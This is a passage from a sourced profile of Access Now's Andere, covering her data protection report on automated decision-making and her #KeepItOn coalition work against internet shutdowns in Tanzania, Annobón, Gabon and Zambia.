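Andere does not appear to have made a public statement specifically about AI in 2025 or 2026. None of the ten newest items on her Access Now profile is about AI. Access Now published on AI in 2026, including a July statement to a global meeting on AI governance and an October post about open AI development, but nothing links them to her.

This account of her views therefore relies on the 2024 report. She and Kathure mostly avoid the term "AI", though they say in a footnote that it can cover even fairly simple systems that follow fixed rules. They see existing data protection law as a useful but incomplete check on automated decision-making systems.

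Some governments have moved towards more specific rules. Angola's draft revision of its data protection law, released in March 2025, would require lenders to explain the algorithm and criteria behind a credit decision and to tell people when a credit report led to a refusal. It also covers partly automated decisions, so adding a human reviewer would not exempt a decision. In Kenya, a Senate committee rejected a separate AI bill in October 2026 because it feared the bill's penalties and compliance rules would hold back local innovation (Ngugi, 2026, *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*). Kenyans challenging an automated decision must still rely mainly on the Data Protection Act.

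## Which coalitions and events has she taken part in?

Most of Andere's coalition work has been with #KeepItOn, which grew from more than 220 member organisations in December 2020 to over 370, from 106 countries, by August 2026. Its global campaign manager is Felicia Anthonio, not Andere, and Anthonio is usually quoted first in its press releases.

The best evidence that Andere herself took part in #KeepItOn is her June 2022 email asking for signatures. Access Now has also quoted her on shutdowns in Tanzania and Equatorial Guinea. Her staff profile lists many other #KeepItOn texts, but the open letters to the presidents of Tanzania and Zambia name only organisations as signatories.

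### How #KeepItOn works

The coalition counts even a block on one platform, or a blackout on one island, as a shutdown. To document one, members need to show that access failed and that the failure was deliberate. Much of their technical evidence comes from the Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI), whose software lets volunteers test whether websites and apps work on their network. When Tanzanians lost access to X for almost 24 hours in August 2024, OONI's data suggested interference with Transport Layer Security, the encryption that protects connections to websites. A broken cable is unlikely to explain that kind of interference on several networks, but the data does not show who ordered it. The coalition was still asking the government and the internet providers to explain in Access Now's *Who blocked access to X in Tanzania* (2024).

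OONI has also signed some of the coalition's statements, so it is not neutral. But its measurements are public, and other organisations can check them against their own data.

Access Now also collects personal accounts, which it says can serve as evidence of harm in court. Courts have become more receptive to such cases. The court of the West African bloc ECOWAS has ruled against shutdowns in Togo, Nigeria, Senegal and Guinea.

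Before an election, the coalition usually writes to the president, with copies to the telecoms regulator and the main operators, and asks for a public promise to keep the internet on. If access fails anyway, it demands restoration and an investigation. Governments can easily ignore the letters. The coalition wrote to Tanzania's government on 8 November 2024, almost three weeks before local elections, and had received no reply when Access Now's *#KeepItOn in Tanzania* (2024) was published.

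Kenya's government had already made such a promise before its 2022 election. On 21 June, five days after Andere's email, Access Now urged the government to keep the promise. In its warning of 1 August, which names Andere, Access Now argued that Kenyans should not suffer a blackout because Meta, the owner of Facebook, had failed to deal with disinformation.

### Tanzania

The oldest item on Andere's profile, the December 2020 collection of Tanzanians' accounts, is about that October's general election. According to Access Now, the telecoms regulator made internet providers install filtering equipment, then disrupted Twitter, WhatsApp and Telegram the day before the vote. It had earlier restricted text messages and voice services. The regulator's director-general wrote that continuing services during the election would probably endanger the country's security, Global Voices (2020) reported.

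The collection contains 11 accounts. Raul Gil, a student and journalist, relied on social media to find clients for her beauty business. Kibiriti Ngoma, who works in law, could reach her clients only through virtual private networks (VPNs), which avoid blocks by routing traffic through another server. The government had effectively banned VPNs too. A campaign chose the accounts, so they show examples of the harm but not how common it was. The Swahili version made them available to many more Tanzanians. It is unclear whether Andere gathered the accounts or wrote the text around them.

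Five years later, the coalition tried to prevent a repeat with an open letter to President Samia Suluhu Hassan, Access Now's *#KeepItOn* (2025). Nearly 40 organisations asked her to promise unrestricted access and to tell state bodies not to order any disruption. The letter was published on 28 October 2025, the day before the general election, but it refers to elections "next week", so the coalition may have drafted or sent it earlier.

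The press release of the same date, also titled *#KeepItOn* (2025), shows Andere's part more clearly because it quotes her. She said the authorities must "course correct and quickly" or risk making it normal to silence the opposition. By then, X had been unavailable since May, officially because it carried pornography.

At about 12:30 on election day, internet traffic in Tanzania fell by more than 90%, according to the internet company Cloudflare. Access began to return on 3 November. Access Now first called this a six-day blackout and later a five-day one, probably because it counted the first and last days differently. Anthonio told Context that it was the country's longest nationwide blackout around an election.

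The government at first gave no reason for the internet shutdown. On 31 October the foreign minister, Thabit Kombo, told the BBC that vandals were mainly using the internet to communicate, according to People Daily's *Tanzanian govt justifies internet shutdown amid post-election tensions* (2025). In January 2026 the president said the response had been essential to "maintain constitutional order" and keep people safe, according to Africanews' *Tanzania president expresses regret over election day internet shutdown* (2026). She also expressed regret for the shutdown and said the government would try to prevent another, according to Associated Press' *Tanzania president remorseful over internet shutdown on election day* (2026).

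The security argument has some basis, since protesters do organise online, but the blackout began while people were still voting and affected everyone. African Union observers said it severely limited their ability to monitor the voting and the count. It also made the violence harder to document. AFP's *A year after Tanzania's bloody election, government critics live in fear* (2026) reports that a government-appointed commission later put the death toll at 518, while rights groups and the opposition say thousands died. The blackout is probably not the only reason for the gap.

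On 8 December 2025 the coalition issued another statement, Access Now's *#KeepItOn* (2025), this time addressed to Meta and the internet providers as well as the government. Five days earlier, Meta had restricted the accounts of Mange Kimambi and Maria Sarungi Tsehai, two Tanzanian activists abroad who were calling for protests on 9 December. The coalition wanted Meta to restore the accounts and publicly resist orders to restrict accounts. The statement is on Andere's profile but does not quote her.

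A government spokesman denied that the authorities had pressured Meta, according to ITWeb Africa's *Meta blocks Tanzania activists' accounts in post-election crackdown*. But Meta's own transparency report shows that the regulator asked for restrictions on three Instagram accounts and that Meta risked having its platforms blocked if it refused. The coalition's case is weaker for Kimambi, because Meta said she had broken its own rules, an explanation she rejected. Meta later restored Sarungi's accounts, according to Kenyans.co.ke's *Meta Restores Tanzania Activist Maria Sarungi's Accounts After Public Pressure Campaign* (2025), but it is unclear how much the coalition's statement contributed.

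The block on X lasted longer. On 24 November 2026 Tanzania's High Court ruled it unconstitutional, according to The Rio Times' *Tanzania Court Orders X Ban Lifted* (2026). The judges found that the rules let regulators remove particular unlawful posts but not ban a whole platform, so the pornography argument could not justify the block. They ordered the authorities to restore access immediately, according to Channel Africa's *Tanzania High court rules X ban unconstitutional*. Tito Elia Magoti and Kumbusho Dawson Kagine brought the case. It is not yet clear whether X is working again in Tanzania.

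### Annobón, Gabon and Zambia

On 20 July 2024, Equatorial Guinea's government cut off internet and mobile services on Annobón, home to about 5,000 people, after residents protested against environmental damage. According to the Internet Society (2024), it reportedly also ordered the satellite provider Starlink to suspend service there. International IDEA (2025) reported that the shutdown stopped hospital and banking services and drove some residents to leave.

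Access Now has quoted Andere on this shutdown at least twice. In August 2024 she described connectivity as essential for "getting to safety if needed". In July 2025, shortly before the shutdown's first anniversary, she described it as part of a pattern of shutdowns against "communities in the margins" that speak out. That month the coalition also asked the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights to help end the shutdown. The Internet Society still listed it as ongoing after 517 days, in about December 2025. The government did not answer the Associated Press's questions about the island.

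Gabon's media regulator suspended social media on 17 February 2026, during a wave of protests over pay and living costs. The regulator blamed hateful and defamatory content, according to the Associated Press' *Gabon suspends access to social media* (2026). OONI found signs of blocking on WhatsApp, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. The Internet Society (2026) cautioned that there were few measurements and that some showed the services working, so the block may not have covered every network.

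On 20 February, the coalition demanded that Gabon immediately lift its suspension of social media, in a statement on Andere's profile. Gabon lifted it eight months later, on 24 October. Cameroon Tribune's *Un usage responsable des réseaux sociaux* reports that by then the country had new rules that set a minimum age of 16 and make users easier to trace. The regulator welcomed the rules when it restored access, and they probably reduced users' anonymity, so this was hardly a clear win for the campaign.

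The outcome was better in Zambia. During the 2021 election, people there lost access to WhatsApp, Facebook and other platforms for up to two days, and civil society groups went to court. The telecoms regulator agreed to a consent judgment, a settlement that binds the parties like any other court order, in which it promised not to exceed its powers by interrupting access and to explain any future interruption within 36 hours.

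The coalition reminded President Hakainde Hichilema of that promise in an open letter of 5 August 2026, Access Now's *#KeepItOn* (2026). Andere's profile includes the letter, but the accompanying press release, also titled *#KeepItOn* (2026), quotes Anthonio and a Zambian campaigner instead of her. There seems to have been no shutdown during the vote on 13 August. The EU Election Observation Mission's *Preliminary Statement* (2026) mentions none, and lists internet shutdowns among the subjects of false claims that fact-checkers debunked. The letter does not deserve all the credit, because the government had already promised in June to keep the internet on. The 2021 lawsuit may have mattered more, because it gave Zambians an order they could enforce.

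### Are shutdowns in Africa increasing?

The coalition counted at least 19 shutdowns in 12 African countries in 2021, and 30 in 15 countries in 2025. The press releases announcing both figures are on Andere's profile.

The number of shutdowns did not rise steadily. *How Africans Can Prepare for Internet Shutdowns* (Sesan, 2023) cites Access Now data showing only nine shutdowns in seven countries in 2022. The Institute for Security Studies reported 21 in 15 countries in 2024, so the increase the following year came from more shutdowns per country.

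Better detection may explain part of the rise, because the coalition has more members than in 2021 and they can report local or brief disruptions that might once have gone unnoticed. The totals are also a poor measure of severity, since blocking one app for a day can count alongside a nationwide blackout. The 2025 figure is good evidence that shutdowns remain common, but weaker evidence that they have become more than 50% more frequent since 2021.

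### MTN in the Republic of Congo

Andere's profile also lists two appeals to MTN Group, a South African telecoms company, both dated 15 December 2025. In one, Access Now and other human rights groups called on MTN to answer for a "dangerous bounty SMS campaign" in the Republic of Congo and for breaches of customers' data by its subsidiaries there. In the other, they asked the company to commission an independent investigation into allegations that MTN Congo had enabled human rights abuses.

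The groups appealed to the parent company, which could investigate its subsidiary from outside the country. Access Now's summaries of the appeals describe unproven allegations and include no reply from MTN. They do not name Andere, so her role in the case is unknown.

### Conferences and panels

Andere spoke at the 2024 web forum about her data protection report. Her other appearances are harder to establish because Access Now's event notices may name only the organisation. For example, Access Now listed itself at CIPESA's 2026 Forum on Internet Freedom in Africa but named no speakers, so it is unclear whether Andere attended. The same caution applies to RightsCon and the Kenyan and African internet governance forums. A speaker list or recording would be much better evidence.
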